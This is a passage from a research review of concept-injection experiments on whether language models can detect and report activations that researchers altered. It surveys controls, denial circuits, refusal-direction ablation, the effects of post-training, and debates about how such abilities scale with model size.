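A factual question may be too easy a control, though, because it looks nothing like the question about injected thoughts. So Lederman and Mahowald wrote absurd questions in the same format. In one, the researcher claims to be able to give the model hands that it can feel, says this will happen in half the trials, and asks whether the model has them now. At one of the best settings for detection, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time. It also answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without steering, it always answered "no" to the cow question.

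The rate for the real question was higher, at 30–60%, so the side effect does not explain all of it. But a substantial part of the raw detection rate may come from a steered model's greater tendency to accept odd claims. A test with questions about the Earth and the Moon would not have revealed this tendency.

Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether a different model, shown only in a transcript, had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about that model, but at many layers it answered "yes" about as often as it did for itself. At some early layers it answered "yes" much more often for itself, which they first took to mean that it had direct access to its own state. But the detection rate also fell when they later gave Qwen an equally long transcript of a conversation with itself, so the prompt's length seemed to have caused the gap. Some of the gap returned with a shorter prompt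 about another model, but they no longer put much confidence in their earlier conclusion.

### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald's main claim is that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the model detects that something unusual has happened and then has to guess what it was. Their most striking evidence comes from Qwen's wrong answers. Of the 4,733 that named a specific concept, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. When prompted only to name a word, Qwen outputs "apple" 97% of the time. In 22.7% of injection trials, its output included a claim of special interest in fruit.

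The wrong guesses other than "apple" also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, as one would expect if the model were falling back on a typical noun. However, the scoring partly explains why the wrong guesses looked unrelated to the injected concepts. The grading instructions accepted any answer in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "weather" for "lightning", so near misses would rarely be counted as wrong. The scoring less easily explains why "apple" was so common among the wrong guesses.

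Three further experiments separate detection from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to have said the concept's name, such as "Bread.", before they asked the question. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4, and naming gained more at every layer. The inserted word caused no false reports when there was no injection, so the model was not simply inferring an injection from the word.

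They also turned off the steering before Qwen answered. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept far less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. For injections between layers 20 and 40, mentions did not fall significantly, so Qwen did not always need active steering to produce the right word.

The last experiment measured how far into its answer the model named a concept. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, and correct ones after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. If the model had identified the concept when it detected the injection, there would be no obvious reason for correct names to take longer.

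Sridharan reached a similar conclusion by naming a concept in the question. He injected either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades", then asked the model whether it detected a thought about, for example, oceans. The matching concept did not shift answers towards "yes" significantly more than the unrelated one in any of the 14 models.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that Qwen's success with the shuffled list shows that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. If researchers inject the concept "truth", for example, its lingering effect might make the model more likely to choose the number next to that word, while a separate signal that doesn't identify the concept makes it answer "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this combination could produce both of their results. They claim only that the model's answers carry information about whether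 researchers injected a concept and which one it was.

### Noticing something odd

Lindsey's test has only two kinds of trial, normal and injected, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual about its state, whatever the cause. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel) adds a third kind, "gaslight", in which the prompt begins with lines such as "You are obsessed with X". These lines make the concept prominent through ordinary text, without any injection.

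At first, the models had only the two original options. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B roughly reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also reported injections in gaslight trials. Gemma-3-27B never reported an injection in normal trials, but it did in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of gaslight trials, so text alone produced reports over four times as often as a real injection did.

This isn't clearly a mistake, because the models had no way to say that the prompt was responsible. When the prompt has just told a model to think about sushi constantly, "I injected a thought" is closer to the truth than "nothing happened". So Singh and colleagues also ran a version where the models could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt, and neither. The models still could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

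Under one wording, though, Llama-3.1-70B's reports of an injection were some evidence that one had occurred. It reported an injection in 40.2% of trials with a real one, 17.3% of gaslight trials and 11.7% of normal trials. But it blamed the prompt in almost as many of the real-injection trials (37.6%), and it called 55% of gaslight trials normal even though the manipulation was in text it could read.

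Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have a reasonable reply. The gaslight text also changes the model's activations, so a model that mistakes the text for an injection may have access to its state and be wrong only about the source. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They did not run the test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and nobody has checked whether that model's hidden signal differs between injections and text.

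Their deeper objection is that even a perfect score would not establish introspection in a strong sense, which has two conditions. The report must depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, which concept injection guarantees. The model must also represent those states as its own. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passed a threshold might be very accurate without representing any state as its own. To distinguish introspection from such a rule, researchers would need to find out how the model produces its report.

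### What "introspection" can still mean

The word covers several claims, and the objections damage some of them much more than others.

| Claim | Best evidence | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| An injection makes "yes" more likely | Most models tested | True, but Llama 8B does this for any question with an obvious "no" |
| The model registers something unusual | Noise control, localisation, tests on two very large open models | Well supported in some models |
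| Its answers reveal which concept was present | Qwen's choices from a shuffled list | Supported for some of nine concepts, perhaps separately from detection |
| It can tell an injection from a manipulated prompt | Llama 70B under one wording | Weak |
| It monitors its states as its own states | None that requires this explanation | Open |

The second claim matters most for the frontier-only hypothesis. The 32B Qwen model can probably notice that something is wrong with its own processing, although by default it answers that it can't. Small models have mostly failed the test of whether they know that someone has altered their activations. Claude hasn't taken that test, so their failure isn't evidence of a difference between small and frontier models.

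### Why the same result may count for less in a small model

Hahami and colleagues note that Claude did not answer "yes" more often to Lindsey's factual control questions, and suggest that the side effect may not arise in models with enough capacity. But they measured logits, while Lindsey counted written answers. If Claude's probability of answering "yes" to a factual question started at 0.001%, an increase of 4.4 logits would produce about one "yes" in 1,200 answers, and Lindsey would almost certainly have seen none. His control shows that injection did not make Claude agree to obvious falsehoods, but it doesn't rule out a shift in the logits.

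Lederman and Mahowald's logit readings give some independent support for a difference between large and small models, since their two very large models showed no general push on factual questions. But one of the two, Qwen3-235B, still accepted the absurd claims about hands and cows fairly often, so size doesn't remove the problem entirely. Sridharan's results also vary too much between models for size alone to predict where the problem will occur.

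Still, a rise in "yes" is probably weaker evidence in a small model. In the 8B Llama, the rise appears whether or not the model detects an injection. As an invented example, suppose a model that can detect injections shows a rise 90% of the time. If a small model without the ability shows one 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. If a large model without the ability shows one 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.5. Results that a push cannot produce, such as the right number from a shuffled list, do not have this weakness.

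## What keeps the capability out of the model's answers?

After an injection, the 32B Qwen model's middle layers leaned towards "yes", but the model answered "no". A gap like this has three main explanations, each with different implications for larger models.

The model may have the information but struggle to interpret the question or to produce an answer in the required form. Larger models cope better with such demands, so the capability should be less hidden in them. Alternatively, post-training may have taught the model to deny having internal states. How hidden the capability is would then depend on how the developer trained the model, and it could be more hidden in a frontier model than in a small one. A third possibility is that the signal is too weak to overturn a default "no", in which case a stronger injection or a better prompt should reveal the capability at any model size. These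 explanations can overlap, since training a model to deny having internal states could be what makes its default "no" so strong.

### When answering is the hard part

The idea that demanding tests hide more capability in small models than in large ones comes from Hu and Frank, who took it from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

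Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding test of each. Two of the abilities were continuing a pattern in a grid of digits and solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together, and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. The coat costs 1.50 dollars, but many people say 3. For these two abilities, the demanding test was to write the answer, and the easier one was to give it a higher probability than the alternatives. The other two abilities were grammar and predicting the last word of a passage. For these, Hu and Frank asked the model a question in the demanding test and read its probabilities directly in the easier one.

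For the tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured the gap in log odds:

gap = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[b / (1 − b)]

Here a is accuracy on the easier test and b is accuracy on the demanding one. Accuracies of 80% and 50%, for instance, give a gap of about 1.39. The gap tended to shrink as models grew, and the effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for every ability except the puzzles. In the Pythia family, which had much less training data than the others, the gap stayed roughly flat. Hu and Frank also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training. On both tasks they tried, the model showed the ability earlier on the easier test.

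All 13 were base models, so post-training cannot have caused these gaps. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) also found, across languages, that base models scored lower when asked about grammar than when tested through their probabilities. The size of a language's gap in the base model helped predict its size after post-training.

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) extended the comparison to 17 newer models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters and tested whether they understand emphasis. If a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, it "only serves drinks at the BAR", but it doesn't follow that it "only serves DRINKS at the bar". Every model gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance. The small models did much worse when asked which sentence was better,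 as Hu and Frank would predict.

In some larger models, however, the gap reversed. Gemma 4 31B was correct in up to 95.3% of cases when asked to choose, far more often than when its choice was inferred from its probabilities. Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, which makes the probabilities of such sentences a noisy measure. A second experiment, which marked emphasis with random symbols, supports this explanation, because accuracy fell more for the probabilities than for the forced-choice questions. So probabilities can also understate an ability, and a large model's written answers may be the better test.

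This explanation fits the naming results from concept injection quite well. Qwen could not produce the word "cat" unaided but could often pick other injected concepts from a list, which is close to Hu and Frank's contrast between writing an answer and choosing one. The explanation fits the yes/no results less well, because the researchers had already written "The answer is" and the model had to add only one word. Without a document, Qwen2.5-72B also did barely better than the 32B model, despite being more than twice the size. The two models differ in training as well as size, so this comparison is only weak evidence against the explanation.

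### A default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, traces how one model comes to answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, usually at layer 37 of 62. At the usual injection strength, the model detected 38% of the injections on average. It always detected "garlic" but never detected 63 other concepts, including "silk" and "mirrors". It made no false reports when trials were numbered 1 to 10, but calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made it claim to detect a thought about apples.

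To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, which are trained to reproduce part of each layer's computation using many simpler features. Some of these features, which the researchers call gates, push the answer towards "no". A typical gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest candidate gates during an injection to the values they have without one, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model claimed an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

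The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no comparable effect. In this model, detection seems to depend more on suppressing a "no" answer than on promoting a "yes".

Hundreds of thousands of features in the layers just after the injection switch off the gates. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a direction it responds to. Some are specific to a concept, such as one that responds to "granite" and other geological terms, while others respond to interjections or changes of subject. Removing a few makes little difference, but removing all those connected to the top-ranked gate roughly doubled that gate's activity during an injection.

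This circuit also gives some reason to doubt that an injection merely pushes the model towards "yes". If one direction in the model were responsible, reversing the injected vector would reverse its effect. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

Gemma therefore provides good evidence for the weak-signal explanation. An injection that only partly suppresses the gates still produces a "no". Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 raised detection from 10.8% to about 39%. A stronger signal helps only up to a point, because steering too strongly makes a model's answers incoherent.

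### Learned denial

Besides the default "no", the model's tendency to refuse requests also helps keep the capability out of its answers. In many chat models, a single direction in activation space controls much of this tendency. Macar and colleagues computed this direction by comparing Gemma's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removed it. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

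Did this improve the model's ability to tell the two cases apart, or just make it readier to say "yes"? Signal detection theory offers a rough check. Suppose every trial gives the model a score, which is higher on average after an injection, and the model says "yes" when the score passes some bar. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, the distance between the two averages is

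d = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. After the removal, d is 0.35 + 1.45, or about 1.8. If d was also 1.8 beforehand, a detection rate of 10.8% implies a false-positive rate of about 0.12%, or one false report in roughly 850 trials. The researchers could easily have seen none. The result is therefore compatible with an unchanged signal and a lower bar, which is what one would expect if the refusal direction had been masking an existing ability. Concepts vary too much for the model to be exact, so the calculation can't rule out some improvement in the signal.

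Removing a random direction of the same size did not help in most settings. Removing the refusal direction also helped in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, though by very different amounts. The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate grew by at most 58.2 percentage points in Gemma and 14.6 in OLMo-3.1-32B, which gained almost nothing on average at strength 2.

In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues targeted denial more directly by fine-tuning the same five models on about 1,000 pairs of answers, teaching them to prefer one answer in each pair. In one set, the preferred answer claimed something that plays the role of a feeling, while the rejected answer said that an AI, unlike humans, has no such thing. Training on this set improved detection in all five models at strength 2, while false positives stayed near zero. Pairs that favoured emotional language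 mainly produced false reports, and pairs that favoured hedging had no effect. The improvement seems to come from undoing the denial, since changing the tone alone did not produce it.

The refusal direction seems to come mostly from post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the direction in post-trained models with its nearest equivalent in base models and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.15, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. That is roughly twice the level expected by chance, so base models have at most a faint precursor. How much refusal hides the capability should therefore depend on the training recipe. A frontier developer who trains a model firmly to disclaim inner states could hide the capability more thoroughly than the makers of a small open model did.

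Denial and the default "no" also seem partly separate. Gemma's gates still behaved the same way after the researchers removed the refusal direction.

### Post-training also creates the ability

Base models don't show the ability openly, as they should if post-training only hid it. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one.

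To find out when the difference appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developer has published versions from each stage of training. The base model made many false reports. So did the next version, which had learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The first version to tell the two kinds of trial apart came after direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt:

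loss = −log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under a copy of the model frozen before training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for w over l grows relative to the frozen copy's.

The researchers then repeated this stage themselves with 5,000 pairs and several variations. The scores below are the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

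| Training added after supervised fine-tuning | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter most, and their subject much less. Pairs about code alone gave +8.3, and multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9. A developer using ordinary preference data could therefore produce the ability unintentionally in a model of 32 billion parameters. This counts against the idea that detection needs frontier scale.

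Answering "no" by default hides weak detections, but it also makes a "yes" informative. A "yes" from the base models is not informative. The gate pattern in Gemma is much weaker in the base model, which suggests that post-training builds the gates rather than just exposing existing ones.

Base models may still carry information about an injection. Their bad scores could partly reflect task demands, since a base model has not been trained to answer as an assistant. Even the post-trained Gemma made false claims when the researchers presented the test as a story about an AI, and a base model may treat the whole conversation as something like a story. The grader also counted incoherent answers as "no", which could lower the detection rate without affecting trials that had no injection. DPO does not fully explain Gemma's performance, since applying it to the Gemma base model gave a score of at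 most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's own post-trained version.

### The drop in Qwen's last layers

It is less clear whether the same account holds for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where "yes" fades just before the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three untested hypotheses.

Post-training may teach the model to deny the capability by penalising claims to unusual abilities, or safety training may do so by discouraging claims of self-awareness. The denial could also come from pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage. Truthful reports by language models about their own activations are rare in text, so a model might assign "yes" a low probability before anyone trains it to deny anything. Finally, the question may be so unlike the training data that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

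These hypotheses would apply differently to larger models. If the mask comes from pretraining, it would probably affect models of every size that learned from similar text, and it might weaken as papers on concept injection enter the training data. If it comes from unfamiliarity, it should be weaker in models that handle strange questions better.

The Gemma results support post-training as the explanation, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the gates a plausible counterpart to the drop in Qwen. But they have not looked for gates in Qwen, and the locations match only loosely. Gemma's gates are spread over layers 45 to 61 of 62, while Qwen's drop comes in the last two or three of 64. They say the most direct test would be to compare base and post-trained models under their own protocol.

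Part of the drop may have causes other than concealment. "Yes" also becomes more likely in Qwen's late layers without an injection, so the final layers may partly be correcting a general lean towards "yes". The logit lens's bias towards some words could also contribute.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that a prompt describing the injection accurately may trigger learned denial, which a vague or poetic question may avoid. This would explain why the document on introspection helped most with the accurate description but gave the least information about the concept with the poetic question (1.21 bits, against 1.66 for the document on the history of human introspection, which never mentions AI). But they also say the vague question may simply be easier.

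### A larger model given the same prompts

Macar and colleagues made one direct comparison of model size, giving seven versions of the prompt to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. With three versions, both models detected injections at moderate rates and had no false positives: Lindsey's original, one that let the model talk about any concept if it noticed nothing, and one with the false claim that only 20% of trials had an injection. Qwen detected more injections than Gemma under all three. A version that required a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen.

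They take this as a sign that the ability is more robust in larger models. The task-demand explanation also predicts the result with the rigid format, since the formatting rule has nothing to do with detecting an injection and hurt the smaller model more. But the two models come from different developers and had different post-training. Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, so its total size exaggerates the difference. The researchers did not trace the gates in Qwen. Larger models also aren't always robust, since the document on introspection roughly halved the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B.

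### Uncovering an ability or installing one

When a model does better after one of these interventions, researchers may have uncovered an ability or installed one. One way to judge is by how much the intervention could have taught the model about the task. A prompt doesn't change the weights. Removing the refusal direction does change the model, but researchers found that direction using harmful and harmless requests, which contain no information about injections. Both interventions are therefore more likely to uncover the model's ability to detect injections than to install it.

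Macar and colleagues' bias vector is a harder case. It is a list of 5,376 numbers that is always added to the output of part of one layer. They trained it on 8,000 examples with the correct answers, covering 400 concepts, and tested it on 100 new concepts. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and detection with the concept correctly named rose by 54.7. There were still no false positives.

The vector is the same in every trial, so information about whether there was an injection has to come from the rest of the network. The vector also helped when the injection came in a later layer than the vector, and the best layers for injection stayed much the same. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly amplifies existing machinery and makes the model more assertive in its reports. This seems mostly right, although the vector also shifted some of the work from the gates to features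 in later layers.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) changed their models much more. They fine-tuned seven post-trained models on 500 concepts to report injections and name the injected concept. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights. The table shows results on 121 new concepts.

| Model | Detected before | Detected after | Named after |
|---|---|---|---|
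| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection in trials without one, but the skill they learned was fairly narrow. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested Gemma 2 9B on concept vectors constructed by other methods. It detected at least 64% of them when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), and at most 9% when the similarity was below 0.3. A model with a general ability to notice interference should have detected more of the dissimilar vectors. But the training data included random vectors with "no" as the correct answer, so the researchers had partly taught the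 model to ignore unfamiliar disturbances.

There is also some evidence that a mechanism existed before training. In the trained Gemma, later layers gradually turn different injected vectors towards one shared direction, which the model then reports as a detection. A simple linear formula predicts where a vector ends up almost as well in the untrained model (cosine similarity of 0.79, against 0.83 after training). Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training redirected an existing process towards a new output. However, any network will carry a disturbance forward in a fairly regular way. Training can build on that regularity, but the regularity does not show that the untrained model could detect anything.

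The side effects also suggest that the changes to the models were substantial. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a general-knowledge test and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school maths problems. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, even without steering. With the changes applied at half strength, Gemma kept most of its score on both tests but detected only 43% of injections. Harding and Sharadin hold that only very light fine-tuning tells us much about the original model, and the full-strength version is hard to describe as light.

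*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the same concern, that fine-tuning may solve the task by adding a task-specific mechanism. For Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuning probably built on something already there, because the closely related Coder model has the hidden signal. For the other models, the jump from almost nothing to 85% or 90% is much weaker evidence about what they could do before fine-tuning.

A model's failure to report a state can be just as ambiguous. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that language models do not report injected pain states. The models may be unable to detect these states, or they may detect them but not report them, because post-training teaches many models to deny states like pain.

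## How do such capabilities change as models grow?

The most direct evidence on size comes from Hahami and colleagues, who tested three open Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and three open Gemma 4 models (about 2, 4 and 26 billion). Injection pushed the 8B Llama towards "yes" whatever the question, so they relied on their two other tests, in which the model had to find the sentence with the injected thought or judge which of two injections was stronger.

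Guessing among five sentences gives 20% accuracy. At its best layer and injection strength, the 1B Llama scored no better than that, while the 3B model scored about 65% and the 8B model about 88%. The Gemma models beat chance at every size. On the strength test with abstract concepts, where guessing gives 50%, they scored about 85%, 90% and 95%. Taken at face value, these results show that the ability appears between 1 and 3 billion parameters and then improves.

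### Best settings and average settings

Hahami and colleagues also ran a ten-sentence version on the three Llama models and reported both the average over all layers and strengths and the best result. Guessing gives 10% in every column except the first.

| Model | Best, five sentences | Best, ten sentences | Average, ten sentences | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 20% or less | 15.4% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
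| Llama 3B | about 65% | 100% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | about 88% | 100% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The best scores suggest a leap between 1B and 3B, but the averages rise gently and stay close to chance. Both can be true if the ability shows up at only a few settings. Suppose that each setting either works perfectly or leaves the model guessing, and that a share s of them work. The average is then

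average = 10% + 90% × s

For the 8B model, s is about 7.6%, or one setting in 13. For the 3B model, it is about one in 20. On this reading, the larger model has more settings that work, but its best setting works no better than the smaller model's.

Taking the best setting can therefore make gradual growth look like a jump. The best score stays near chance until one setting works, after which it can reach 100% and stop rising. Luck also raises the best score. The 1B model was tested on 24 combinations of layer and strength, with about 500 trials each. If it had guessed every time, its best combination would have scored about 12.6% on average, so its 15.4% is little evidence of ability.

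Averages have the opposite problem, since they include settings where success is unlikely, such as injections that are too weak or in the last few layers. Injection strengths are also hard to compare across models. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length, so a strength of 5 disturbs a model less if its activations are normally larger.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The 3B and 8B models both reached 100% with ten sentences but did worse with five, which should be easier, and the paper doesn't explain why. The 8B model also comes from an earlier Llama release than the other two. The largest Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, so it is a doubtful example of a larger model.

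The scoring may also have missed a weak effect in the 1B model, because an answer counted as correct only if the right number had the highest logit. An injection could have made the right number more likely without putting it first, just as injection made "yes" more likely in the 32B Qwen model while the answer stayed "no".

### Training the smallest model

Hahami and colleagues then used LoRA to train the Llama models on the task, injecting a concept into one of ten sentences and teaching each model to give that sentence's number. After at most 3,000 examples, the 1B model's average accuracy on new concepts rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, with 100% in its best setting. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Training on random vectors instead of concept vectors raised the average to just 14.9%.

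Training reversed the order of the three models, so the smallest now had the highest average. This may be partly because the training injections went into layers 0 to 15, which are all the layers of the 1B model but only the first half of the 8B model. The test covered all layers of both.

Hahami and colleagues conclude that even 1B models have what introspection requires and lack only the right training signal. If they mean that the ability was already there but hidden, their result doesn't establish it. The untrained model scored at chance, and the training examples included the correct answers, so training could have created the ability. Training on location did raise the 1B model's average on the strength test, which it was not trained on, from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would score 50%.

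The result shows that 1 billion parameters are enough to do the task. The model failed before the additional training because of what it had learned until then, so that failure doesn't mark a fixed minimum size.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The question of whether abilities switch on at a certain model size predates concept injection. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The frontier-only hypothesis is a claim that an ability is emergent in this sense, with the size threshold just below the frontier.

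Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of abilities that appear only in larger models. In the GPT-3 family, scores on three-digit addition and similar sums stayed close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs to train (a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation). In Google's LaMDA family, scores rose at 68 billion parameters. GPT-3 failed at every size on another test, which asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later succeeded.

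Wei and colleagues warned that the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better data could lower it. They also noted that strict scoring might hide steady progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this second point into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

Their argument starts from a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, then

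accuracy = p^L

Take an answer of ten tokens and five imaginary models, each larger than the one before:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

Each model improves on the last by the same amount, but if only perfect answers count, the first three score close to zero and then scores rise suddenly. On a 100-question test, the first model would most likely score zero.

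Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

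Lindsey's standard for Claude multiplies probabilities in the same way, because an answer must be coherent, report an injection and name the right concept. Suppose a small model manages these at rates of 70%, 25% and 20%, where each rate counts only answers that passed the previous step. It succeeds in 3.5% of trials, or about two in 50. A larger model with rates of 90%, 50% and 50% succeeds in 22.5%. No single step improved by more than a factor of 2.5, but the final score rose more than sixfold. A gap between Claude and a small open model on this standard could therefore come from modest differences at each step. (These rates are invented.)

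### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Strict scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, using two continuous measures. These were the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth. On both measures, performance stayed flat until the model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain point, then improved.

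Small models can also change abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including ones based on vocabulary and word length, shifted at the same moment. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which jumps reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

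Flat probabilities across model sizes are stronger evidence against a hidden capability than flat written answers are. If an injection doesn't make "yes" more likely, the result can't be explained by sampling that was too coarse to reveal the ability, which is the usual explanation for a masked ability. The prompt or an earlier part of the network could still be masking it.

### Moving the threshold

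Even a real jump may move when researchers change the training. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when larger models would acquire an ability that smaller ones lacked. They described performance with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, A is how fast the score improves, and E is the pretraining loss at which improvement begins. A model with a higher loss than E guesses. Fine-tuning on the task raised E, so weaker models began to succeed, and more fine-tuning data raised it further. To predict when models will succeed without fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to the relationship between E and the amount of fine-tuning data, then extended it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

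"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" fitted a curve to predict when models would start to score above chance on four tests. It fitted the curve using only versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or close to chance on all four, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate on all four tests. The paper also measured how far ahead the method could predict by leaving out the strongest 3B versions. For MMLU and a set of school maths problems, the method worked with models that had used about a quarter of the computing power needed to rise above chance. For the other two tests, it worked only with models that had used about half.

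A fourfold increase in training compute is not large. Compute grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a developer who increases both equally gets a model only twice as large. Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved just 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no such model existed to check the prediction.

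Snell and colleagues' method works whether or not the small model already has the ability. They say they don't know if fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or makes a later change happen sooner. The same question applies to the 1B Llama's progress after training.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found a larger shift in a study of 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² FLOPs, roughly the scale of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 similar questions, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the scale of a model with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after.

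Much of the original threshold seems to have come from the test format, because small models were bad at choosing among lettered options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead compared how likely each answer was as a continuation of the question, scores rose more smoothly with scale. Hu and Frank found a similar effect of test demands with grammar.

The same study suggests caution when comparing models from different years. For the same amount of compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on the maths problems. After all the models were fine-tuned equally on each task, the difference almost disappeared. A gap that looks like an effect of size may therefore come from what the newer or larger model was trained on.

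### Abilities that small models never learn

Some abilities may still be out of reach for small models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that a larger model learns parts of its training data that a smaller one would not learn however long it trained.

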